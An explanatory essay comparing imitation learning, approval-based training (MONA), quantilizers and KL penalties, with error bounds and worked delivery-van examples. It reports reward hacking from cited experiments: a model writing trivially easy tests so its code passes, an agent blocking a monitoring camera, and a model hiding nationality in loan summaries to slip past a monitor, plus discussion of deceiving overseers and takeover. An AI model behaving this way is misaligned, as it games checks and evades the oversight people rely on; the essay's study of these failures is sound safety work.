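# Imitating Human Methods in AI Training, and the Limit It Sets on Capability

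## Rewarding results, approving steps, and copying a person

Imitation learning trains an AI agent to predict what a person would do in a given situation and then do it. The two main alternatives are to reward the agent for the results it achieves or for taking steps that a person judges to be good. Imitation is far more common than the term suggests. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. Large language models begin the same way, by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote.

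Imitation interests AI safety researchers because a system that copies humans should behave in familiar ways. But copying may also limit the system to what humans can already do. How tight that limit is depends a good deal on whether people give the system examples to follow, judge each of its steps, or only score the final result.

### One delivery round, trained in different ways

Suppose a company wants an agent to direct a delivery van carrying forty parcels. After each delivery, the agent considers the van's location, the remaining parcels, the time and the traffic, then picks the next stop. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and training adjusts that rule.

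The company could use an *outcome reward*, which depends on the result of the round, not on the steps that led to it. It might score each round by when the van returns, with a penalty for every parcel not marked as delivered. The agent tries thousands of rounds in a simulator, and training makes the choices that came before good scores more likely, without anyone having to know which stops were good choices.

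This is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the notation of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the agent picks the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards, where a reward *k* steps away counts for γ^*k* of its value, with γ between 0 and 1. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count in this sum. With γ close to 1, a choice at nine in the morning gets credit for an early finish at four. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. With a long horizon, the agent can discover that a seemingly pointless first stop saves time six hours later. It can also discover that it finishes by lunch if it leaves parcels in a hedge and marks them as delivered. Researchers call this second kind of discovery reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not have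 wanted.

Alternatively, the company could ask an experienced dispatcher to rate each proposed stop, before the van moves, on how much it will help with the rest of the round. The dispatcher is the *overseer*, and her rating is *approval*. Training pushes the agent towards highly rated steps without waiting to see when the van gets back. The optimisation horizon is a single step, but the agent can still learn to plan ahead because the dispatcher considers later stops when she rates each one.

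Farquhar and colleagues use this combination in their method. Their agent maximises the immediate reward plus an approval reward for the present step, and the approval may not depend on observing what the step led to. They prove, using a diagram of which quantities influence which, that such an agent has an incentive to affect its present reward and approval but not later ones. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests so easy that almost any code would pass. The approval-trained model earned a lower measured reward but wrote code that did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The episodes had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues state that approval does not protect against a single step that fools the overseer.

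Finally, the company could skip scores and ratings and use *behaviour cloning*. It records one of its drivers, the *demonstrator*, for a year, noting each situation and the stop the driver chose. Training then adjusts the policy π to make the driver's choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log π(*a*|*s*) over all the recorded pairs of situation *s* and action *a*. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, stresses that behaviour cloning reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour regardless of the demonstrator's goals. For example, if the driver parks outside a particular café at eleven every morning, the van will learn to park there too.

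Many real systems fall in between. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, gives the example of an AI that advises a business. Developers could train it on the financial returns from past trades, launches and hires, so that it learns actions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who uses AI tools to help them think. Or they could train it to imitate those actions and use predicted long-term returns only to choose among actions that look about equally good.

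### How approval shrinks into copying

Seeking a person's approval amounts to copying them if they are strict enough. In the 2010s, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Suppose the dispatcher oversees such an agent and gradually becomes stricter. At first she gives a good rating to any stop that seems sensible to her. Then she marks down stops that differ much from what she would have chosen, and later those that differ at all. Once she approves only of her own choice, an agent that maximises her approval does what she would have done.

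If the overseer gives full marks to the best action she can think of and zero to every other action, and the agent can predict her ratings exactly, the agent carries out her instructions. In the discussion under his post *Recent AI safety work*, Christiano wrote that in the limit an approval-directed agent is "more like an emulation" of the overseer. But he added that the overseer can use the agent's help when deciding what to approve, so the agent comes to resemble a person with a very capable assistant.

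Even with a strict overseer, an agent that maximises approval behaves differently from a clone. The clone reproduces the demonstrator's whole mixture of behaviour. If the driver goes left seven times in ten, so does the clone, while the agent that maximises approval goes left every time.

In a post on the website Arbital, Christiano called these methods "act-based". Approval-directed agents take the action the user would most approve of, imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners take the action the user would prefer them to take. A narrow value learner in the van might infer from the dispatcher's habits that she dislikes driving past schools at three o'clock, and so avoid them at that time. All three methods work from the user's preferences about the act at hand rather than pursuing some distant result.

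Christiano acknowledges that there is no sharp boundary between "narrow" and broad preferences. A chess player, for example, can have preferences about the next move, about keeping a bishop, about winning the game, and about what winning would do for their reputation. He also acknowledges that all of these agents are limited to the user's foresight. He responds that the user can consult other AI systems, delegate to people they trust, or take several days to evaluate a decision that the machine made in seconds.

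When the overseer is less strict, approval allows actions that copying does not. In a forum discussion of Christiano's proposal, one reader observed that an overseer may approve of a creative action that they would never have thought of themselves. The dispatcher may never have considered doing the industrial estate before dawn but may see at once that it is a good idea. Theorists can prove, under stated conditions, that acting on approval improves on copying. The same discussion also included a warning that an agent that searches hard for highly rated actions may find one that the overseer rates highly by mistake, while an agent that only predicts what a person would do has less reason to try such unusual actions.

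### What makes a step recognisable

Advocates of human-style training often say that it keeps each step of a system's behaviour recognisable. "Recognisable" can mean that a person would have taken the step, would approve it in advance, or can check it after seeing it. Each meaning sets a different limit on capability, and arguments about whether there is a "human ceiling" can easily go wrong when the meaning changes partway through.

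In the strictest sense, imitating human methods means taking only steps that *a person would have taken*. This limits the machine to choices the demonstrator already makes, though it may make them faster and without getting tired.

Strict copying may fall well short of that ceiling. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano describes a game in which a human and a machine both attempt a task, an evaluator tries to tell their outputs apart, and each tries to pass for the other. The machine can learn the task only if both players can do it in ways the evaluator cannot distinguish. For example, if the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine cannot learn to move by playing this game, because they share no way of moving.

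A person might approve a step in advance even if they could not have thought of it themselves. Recognising a good idea is often easier than having it, and an agent can propose far more ideas than a person would. An agent trained on such approval is therefore limited to steps that it can find and that the overseer can see the point of.

That second constraint could be severe in technical work. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics*, imagines an AI inventing nanotechnology that considers a plan phrased in terms of "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer doesn't know what those words mean, so they can't rate the plan. Farquhar and colleagues suggest putting much more effort into the ratings, through prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects. They also suggest letting the agent explain its proposal first, though they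 note that this gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer to approve a bad step.

The loosest meaning is a step that a person *can check once it is shown*. The dispatcher would reject a zigzagging route at a glance, but if she adds up the driving times, she may find that it saves twenty minutes.

The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a human overseer could not have predicted how good it was, so training on advance approval would probably have discouraged it.

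The dispatcher can check the zigzag route by arithmetic before the van leaves, but the players came to appreciate Move 37 after they had seen the rest of the game. When a check relies on what happened afterwards, approval starts to turn back into an outcome reward and loses some of its protection against reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacks spread over several steps can return when approval depends on outcomes, even if the optimisation horizon is a single step.

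Go is also an unusually easy case, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the score only roughly measures what people want, a strategy that nobody understands may be a discovery or a way of exploiting the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. So under this meaning, capability is limited by what humans can verify. That limit is very high for routes, but for a hiring policy or a thirty-year forecast it may be little higher than the limit set by advance approval.

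### The safety case for imitation

In *Against mimicry*, another of the Arbital posts, Christiano describes a "copycat" agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. The main advantage of this strict copying is that the agent "never does anything you wouldn't do". The user can be confident that it will not carry out an elaborate scheme to seize power, unless the user would do so in its place. The user cannot have the same confidence in an agent rewarded for outcomes, because training favours harmful schemes if they raise the score.

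In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) apply this reasoning to human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who had such control would accept extinction. A machine that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person. Improving the learning algorithm makes an imitator a better copy, which moves it further from that behaviour. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained for competence rather than likeness to humans, and they think regulators should treat the two differently.

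Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, one of which concerns copying a person who plans. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) starts from the fact that human decisions come out of a planning process. A good imitator will presumably learn an approximation of that process, but not exactly the right one. A person plans over a limited period and with limited ambitions, and the machine might infer a version without those limits. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations may settle on the first. The resulting machine would pursue human-looking aims with inhuman thoroughness, even taking control of everything that might get in the way.

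Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to account for all of its data, and the data rule this out. No human has ever planned optimally, if that includes taking over the world to be sure of success. Even spending hours on the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from that. A model that acted like a human in most contexts and like an unlimited optimiser in a few special ones would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. They suspect that the objection switches between two meanings of competence, using ordinary careful work to make the machine's mistake seem natural and total control to make it seem dangerous.

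The reply seems strong against the claim that a very good imitator would make this particular mistake, but weaker if the imitator is merely decent. In the discussion under his post, Krueger said he did not expect anyone to achieve indistinguishable imitation on a deadline, and that he was worried about the systems people might actually build in the coming decades. Much therefore depends on how good the copy is and what it does in situations its data do not cover.

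Christiano has a simpler example of an imperfect copy going wrong, without any hidden planning. A person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot can knock the pile over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks. Always stacking slowly would never quite match the person, while always knocking the pile over would match 5% of the time. By several natural measures of likeness, then, the robot's best available imitation is to fail in every trial. The user wants it to stack the blocks successfully and slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concluded that a realistic copycat isn't guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and that falling back on maximising a rater's score is a sensible response. The designer is then relying on approval again, with the risk that the system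 fools the rater.

Approval has its own safety argument, though a less absolute one. Byrnes, following the researcher Abram Demski, argues that an agent rewarded according to a person's later verdict can gain by deceiving or brainwashing that person. If the person as they are now judges the plan instead, they will give "brainwash the overseer" a low rating, and the agent will not carry it out. Byrnes does not think this settles the matter, because no human could rate the billions of small decisions involved. A learned substitute would have to rate them, and its ratings may differ from the person's.

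### Two arguments about the ceiling

One argument is that performing far better than any person requires open-ended search over outcomes. People developed language, mathematics and industry by trying things and keeping what worked, with nobody to copy. A model that imitates people acquires their skills but not the process that would extend those skills. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a model that watches a game-playing program improve over a million rounds of training. The model may learn to reproduce the play it saw, but once its own training stops it cannot keep improving as the program would. Training on an overseer's approval raises the limit on capability only as far as the overseer's understanding allows. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agents will miss strategies that are very good but incomprehensible. Ought, which favours human-style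 methods, concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results outperformed those built from understandable parts.

The rival argument is that many small human-style steps, combined and repeated, can exceed what any person can do while each step stays recognisable. In Ought's example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. If a long task divides into short pieces that a person could do or judge, a machine can do far more of those pieces than a person could, and faster. Christiano suggests that the person being copied could also have help. An AI could copy a person who already has an AI's help, and a later AI could copy a person helped by that one. He and others developed this idea under the name of amplification.

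## What theory says about moving from copying to optimising

A perfect copy of an expert does exactly as well as the expert, but real copies make mistakes, and in a long task one mistake tends to lead to others. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Suppose the delivery van's clone makes the driver's choice 99 times in 100 in situations the driver met. It will soon make a wrong choice and reach a street where the driver never was at that hour. The recordings don't cover that situation, so the clone is more likely to make a second mistake, which takes the van even further from anything in the recordings.

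### What a 1% error rate costs

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the clone's error rate in the situations the demonstrator met, let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost something between 0 and 1. If *J* stands for the expected total cost, then

*J*(clone) ≤ *J*(demonstrator) + *T*²ε.

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra term is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total loss on a 100-step task cannot exceed 100, so the bound allows the clone to fail completely.

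A clone with a 1% error rate can fail at all 100 steps, but only if its errors fall in an unlucky pattern. The error rate is an average over all the steps, so a clone that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right if it were where the demonstrator was, has an error rate of exactly 1%. If that first mistake is irreversible, the clone fails at every step. Evenly spread errors do less harm. If every step carries an independent 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the clone fails at about 37 steps on average. In an example Matti Kääriäinen constructed for sequence prediction, a second mistake can cancel the first, and the same error rate gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. Both figures are still far higher than the single mistake one might expect from a 1% error rate over 100 steps.

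An obvious remedy is to let the learner make mistakes and then ask the expert what to do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

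For a learner that has a low error rate in the situations it gets *itself* into, the bound improves to

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε,

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare the learner with a series of hybrids, in which the learner acts for the first so many steps and the expert finishes the task. Giving the learner one more step adds at most *u*, and only when the learner disagrees with the expert, which happens with probability ε on average. There are *T* steps to hand over, hence *uT*ε.

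If a wrong turn delays the driver by at most one step, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most one step of delay in total, compared with 100 under the first bound. If recovering takes five steps, the total is at most five. When a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of the task's length. The 1% error rate is also harder to achieve, because the learner has to match the expert in odd situations as well as familiar ones. The expert has to stay available too, because the number of training cycles in the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

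Later work found that plain copying can sometimes keep error from growing with the square of the round's length, even without this extra help. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that for discrete choices, such as which stop comes next, it can be enough to use the logarithmic loss, which behaviour cloning with log π(*a*|*s*) already does. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts this with much worse results for continuous actions. Adding up the logarithms over a round gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole round, so the learner is in effect fitting complete rounds. If the expert is consistent and the learner can represent the expert's policy, the chance that the clone departs from the expert *at all* during a round shrinks as the number of recorded rounds grows, and does not depend on the length of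 the rounds.

This doesn't help a clone that errs on 1% of steps, which has a 63% chance of going wrong somewhere in 100 steps if errors are independent. But longer recordings contain more examples to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. If the clone departs from the expert in only 1% of *rounds*, the extra cost is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is as good as interactive correction achieved with *u* = 1.

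The assumption that the learner can represent the expert exactly is strong. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose sensors detect the road differently from a human driver. If the driver brakes because of something the car cannot detect, more recordings of human driving will not remove the car's error.

Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, are harder still. A clone can match a discrete choice exactly, but its steering angle will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some seemingly harmless settings, the clone's error when it acts on its own is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, for example, the deviation is nearly 14,000 times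 as large after 100 steps. In the worst case, no change to the learning procedure alone can avoid this, so *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* studies changes to how the clone acts and what data it gets. In action chunking, the clone commits to a short run of actions at a time. Exploratory data collection gives it examples from outside the expert's usual path.

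A realistic copy usually falls somewhat short of its demonstrator, and sometimes far short. All these methods use only the expert's choice of action and ignore how much worse the alternatives would have been, so turning one street early and driving into a canal each count as one error. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) extended the interactive approach to account for how bad each action's consequences are. With that information, a learner can avoid serious mistakes and also detect when the expert's own choice was not the best one.

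### One step beyond the expert

MONA, the approval-based method of Farquhar and colleagues, uses information of this kind. In each situation *s* the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, meaning an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

How well the agent performs depends on who the overseer assumes will take the later actions. Let *V*(*s*) be the total reward expected if an expert acts from situation *s* onwards. Suppose the overseer's approval for an action equals the expected *V* of the situation it leads to. The agent then chooses each action as if the expert will take all the later ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove in Theorem C.4 that an agent trained this way gets at least as much expected reward as the expert from every situation.

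The proof uses the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, and its reasoning resembles that for the hybrids of learner and expert above. If the agent chooses the first action and then hands over to the expert, the total cannot be lower than the expert's own, because the expert's usual action was among the options. For the same reason, the total cannot fall if the agent also chooses the second action before handing over. Repeating this to the end of the task leaves the agent choosing every action, with a total at least as high as the expert's. A perfect copy can only equal the expert. Farquhar and colleagues describe copying as a "0-step" improvement and their own method as a one-step improvement.

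Theorem C.3 covers an overseer with perfect foresight. If the overseer's approval equals the value expected from following the best possible policy, then the agent's policy is also optimal, even though its training optimises only the current step. Farquhar and colleagues call this an existence proof. Anyone who could supply such approval would already know how every situation turns out under the best policy, and so would have nearly solved the problem.

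Both theorems concern measured reward. If the score has a loophole, the agent may earn "at least as much as the expert" by finding a loophole that the expert did not.

### Left, Right and a second round

A small example shows how the improvement builds up. An agent first goes Left or Right, then takes either the usual action or an unusual one. On the Left, the usual action earns 5 and the unusual one earns 6. On the Right, the usual action earns 2 and the unusual one earns 20. The expert would take the usual action on either side, and so goes Left to earn 5 rather than Right to earn 2.

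A perfect copy of the expert earns 5. In the first round of approval, the overseer values each side by what the expert would earn there, 5 on the Left and 2 on the Right, so the agent goes Left. There it compares the immediate rewards, takes the unusual action and earns 6. It also learns that the unusual action is better on the Right, but this makes no difference yet because it never goes Right.

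In the second round, the overseer values each side by what the improved agent would earn there. Left is now worth 6 and Right is worth 20. The agent goes Right and earns 20, the same as it would with a full search over all four possibilities.

| Training | Value of Left | Value of Right | What the agent does | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copying | not used | not used | Left, usual action | 5 |
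| Approval based on the expert's prospects | 5 | 2 | Left, unusual action | 6 |
| Approval based on the improved agent's prospects | 6 | 20 | Right, unusual action | 20 |
| Full search, or ideal approval | 6 | 20 | Right, unusual action | 20 |

In general, each round makes one more decision optimal, counting back from the end of the task. A van with forty stops would need at most forty rounds. However, the theorem assumes that the agent improves its choices everywhere, including places the expert avoids. If every training run began at the fork and the agent always went Left, it would never encounter the 20, so a second round would change nothing.

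The overseer's task is also much harder in the second round. She has to assign a value of 20 to a direction that has never earned anyone more than 2. Her own experience doesn't help, because she would have taken the usual action there. She needs to know what the improved agent would do and understand why it would work.

Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The safest is for the overseer to imagine finishing the task herself. In the example, this gives only the first-round values. The next is for her to estimate how useful an action will be given that the *agent* will carry on, but without watching what it does. They expect this will often be the right choice. On the Right, it gives 20 only if the overseer can follow the reason for the unusual action. She could also delegate the estimate to a prediction market or a research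 team. Traders might then correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the agent will get it by cheating.

She could also let the improved agent go Right in a realistic simulator and record its reward. This produces the 20 without anyone having to understand how the agent got it, but it brings back most of the danger of outcome rewards. If the van gets its 20 by leaving parcels in a hedge, the second round of training teaches it to take the route to that hedge.

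One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments shows how this goes wrong. A language model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write gloomier summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, which got past the monitor and steered the model's decision. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without information about nationality. But when the researchers based approval on a fixed copy of the model's decision after it read the summary, the coded summaries came back, because the agent had learned to use them to influence the copy's decision.

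Byrnes thinks that even honest prediction is too much to expect of an auditor. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* he imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To know whether this is an excellent idea, the auditor would need to understand the current state of the design about as well as the AI does. To steer the AI, her ratings would also have to distinguish the email from perhaps a million similar proposals that would not advance the project, so finding it reasonable is not enough. Byrnes expects audits to become almost as much work as redoing the project.

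Byrnes also sees a problem with steps that gather information. Suppose the AI proposes buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor cannot tell whether it is unsure, and training rewards the AI for whatever explanation sounds best to her. Byrnes accepts that this kind of supervision avoids rewarding an AI for small, unnoticed grabs for power in the real world. He doubts that an AI trained this way could do much of significance, but his doubt rests on his expectation that future systems will learn somewhat like brains do, and he says it may not apply to language models.

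Byrnes's objection applies most strongly to the later rounds. In the first round, the overseer only needs to know how well she could do from each position, and experts often know this. In each later round, she must judge the prospects of an agent less like her than the last. Proposals such as iterated amplification try to make the overseer stronger as the agent improves. Without such help, approval stops producing gains once she can no longer see where they would come from. AlphaGo's Move 37 lay beyond that point, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned it.

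### What happened when researchers tried it

The experiment in which a language model wrote its own tests before writing code clearly shows what a short horizon prevents. Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash and told it to behave like a bad programmer, because the ordinary model was already too good at such problems to learn much. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. The code then earned a reward according to the proportion of the tests it passed. Both training methods used the same scores, but ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the choice of tests credit for the code's later success.

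After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that were easy to pass. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote even simpler programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent gained nothing in the first step from making the second one easy, and it wrote code that sorted the list. It could still have cheated within the second step by copying the expected answers from the tests into the code.

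The Camera Dropbox experiment tested longer tasks. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes towards a hole and gets 1 point for each box that falls in. The designers want it to deliver only one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then deliver both. Because the grid is so small, the researchers could vary the optimisation horizon and observe the effect.

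With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent delivered a single box. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random noise to the approval. The agent now needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it usually did so without cheating at some intermediate horizon. MONA training also removed the habit from an agent that started out always blocking the camera. This suggests that the method changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from discovering the trick.

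Looking further ahead does not always improve an agent's results, though. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly. Only a search over the full length of the task is guaranteed to do best. A short-sighted agent may also set up a long reward hack by accident and exploit it once it comes within its horizon, but Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than an agent finding the hack by planning for it.

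The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. That is a fair way to test whether a short horizon removes the incentive to cheat, but it leaves open whether an overseer who doesn't know the solution could provide good enough approval.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt at this harder problem. Heath trained one simple classifier to estimate the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to estimate the chance that it belonged to cheating, then used the difference between the two estimates as the approval. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent also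 never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The absence of cheating means little here, because the agent mostly failed to do anything and, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The pilot runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the cheating. Heath's experiment does show that replacing perfect approval with a learned approximation matters, even on a board with sixteen squares.

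### Choosing from the better human-like actions

A designer can also move away from copying without an overseer who rates each step, for example by starting from what people do and favouring the actions that score well. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, the *quantilizer*, as a safer alternative to one that maximises its score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger of maximising with a machine that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

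A quantilizer needs a base distribution *D*, which gives the probability that a person would take each action, and a score for ranking the actions. It keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of the probability and samples from that part in proportion to *D*. With *q* = 0.1, it behaves like a person on the best tenth of their days, as measured by the score. With *q* = 1, it copies people exactly. As *q* approaches zero, it picks only the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

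A quantilizer is attractive because it limits the expected harm, even from harms that the score leaves out. Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action more likely by a factor of 1/*q*, so no action has a probability above *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 be the harm an action does, which the designer may know nothing about. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from copying people. If people cause a crash once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000.

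This safety limits what the agent can achieve. In the Left and Right example, each pair of choices can be treated as a single plan. Suppose people take the usual Left plan (worth 5) 90% of the time, the unusual Left plan (worth 6) 9% of the time, and the plan worth 20 once in a million attempts. Nearly all their other attempts use the plan worth 2. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes the plan worth 6 about 90% of the time and the plan worth 5 nearly all the rest, averaging about 5.9. It takes the plan worth 20 once in 100,000 attempts. To take that plan every time, it needs *q* to be one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a million times as much harm as copying.

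A simple approximation is to draw *N* actions from a model of human behaviour and use the best one. No action can then be more than *N* times as likely as it is under the model, so *N* corresponds to 1/*q*.

Applying the method to single steps instead of whole plans can take an agent much further from human behaviour. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it was among people, because the factor of 10 applies at every step. Steps that each score only slightly better than usual can add up to a plan very unlike anything people do, which may be good or bad.

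### Charging the agent for departing from people

Developers of language models commonly use another method. They reward the model for good answers and charge it for moving away from the model they started with, which got most of its habits from human text. The charge is a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π₀ is the base policy and π the new one, the divergence is the average, over actions drawn from π, of log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)). Training maximises

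average reward − β × divergence,

where the number β sets the price of departing from the base policy.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy π* by multiplying each base probability by exp(*r*(*a*)/β), where *r*(*a*) is the reward, and dividing by the total *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective turns it into β log *Z* minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first part does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

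π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β).

When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every action, so the agent copies the base policy. When β is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the highest-scoring of the actions the base policy ever takes.

An action that people *never* take keeps a probability of zero, since zero times any number is zero. No reward is large enough to change that. An action that people take very rarely is another matter. Suppose the usual action has a base probability close to 1 and a rare one has a probability of one in a million. For the rare action to become as likely as the usual one, its advantage in reward has to make up for the factor of a million:

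exp(gain/β) = 1,000,000, so gain/β = log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8.

β has to be about the gain divided by 13.8. The rare plan on the Right earns 15 more than the usual plan on the Left, so a β of about 1.1 is enough. For an action that people take once in a billion times, β has to be about the gain divided by 20.7. This is not much more demanding, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the action's rarity.

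This makes the KL penalty better than a quantilizer at reaching unusual good actions, but worse at avoiding unusual bad ones. A quantilizer uses the score only to rank actions, so the size of a mistake in the score doesn't matter unless it changes the ranking. Under a KL penalty, the size matters a great deal. Suppose the score wrongly gives 100 to a harmful plan that people follow once in a billion times. With β = 1.1, the agent will follow that plan almost every time, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would follow it at most once in 100 million.

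Farquhar and colleagues have reservations about both methods. They argue that the distance a KL penalty measures is not directly related to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is, and that the right penalty strength is hard to choose when the overseer cannot detect the cheating. For quantilizers, they find it hard to know which base distribution to use and how small *q* can safely be.

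A quantilizer and a KL penalty can only shift probability among things people already do. If nobody ever took the unusual action on the Right, neither could reach the 20, while an overseer who saw the action's value could still approve it. In practice the limit is less sharp, because a neural network seldom gives any action a probability of exactly zero. But an agent that learns from samples still has to draw an action before it can learn that the action scores well.

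The limit also depends on what counts as one action. If a plan has ten steps, and people take each step one time in four when they reach it, a model that has copied people step by step will produce the whole plan about once in a million attempts, even if nobody has ever carried it out. A reward gain of 13.8 times β is then enough to make the plan as common as one that the model almost always follows.

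## When a model outperforms the people it copied

A model trained without any reward or overseer can outperform the people it copies if it copies many of them at once. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "transcendence" for cases where the model scores higher than its best demonstrator, and it calls the demonstrators "experts" even when they are weak.

In their definition there are *k* experts. For each question, one expert picked at random supplies the answer, and the model learns from a great many such answers without knowing who gave them. If *R*(*f*) is the average reward that a policy *f* earns over a set of test questions, the model transcends its experts when

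*R*(model) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ),

where the maximum is over all the experts. Beating the average expert is not enough.

### Why an exact copy falls short

Suppose the model has unlimited data and can represent any policy. Behaviour cloning then gives it the average of the experts' policies. If half the experts would answer A and half would answer B, the model answers A half the time. Drawing an answer from this average amounts to picking an expert at random and using their answer, so the expected reward is

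*R*(model) = (*R*(*f*₁) + … + *R*(*f*ₖ)) / *k*.

Zhang and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that a model that copies several experts never beats the best one, because its score is the average of theirs and an average cannot exceed its largest member. For example, a model that copies three dispatchers whose decisions score 50, 60 and 70 scores 60. More data and a bigger network don't help, because they only bring the model closer to the average.

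The proof assumes that the model draws its answers in proportion to their probability and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Relaxing either assumption can allow the model to outperform the experts it copied.

### Turning a copy into a vote

Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As τ approaches zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, which is the one with the most support among the experts. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote, although the winning answer may have less than half the votes.

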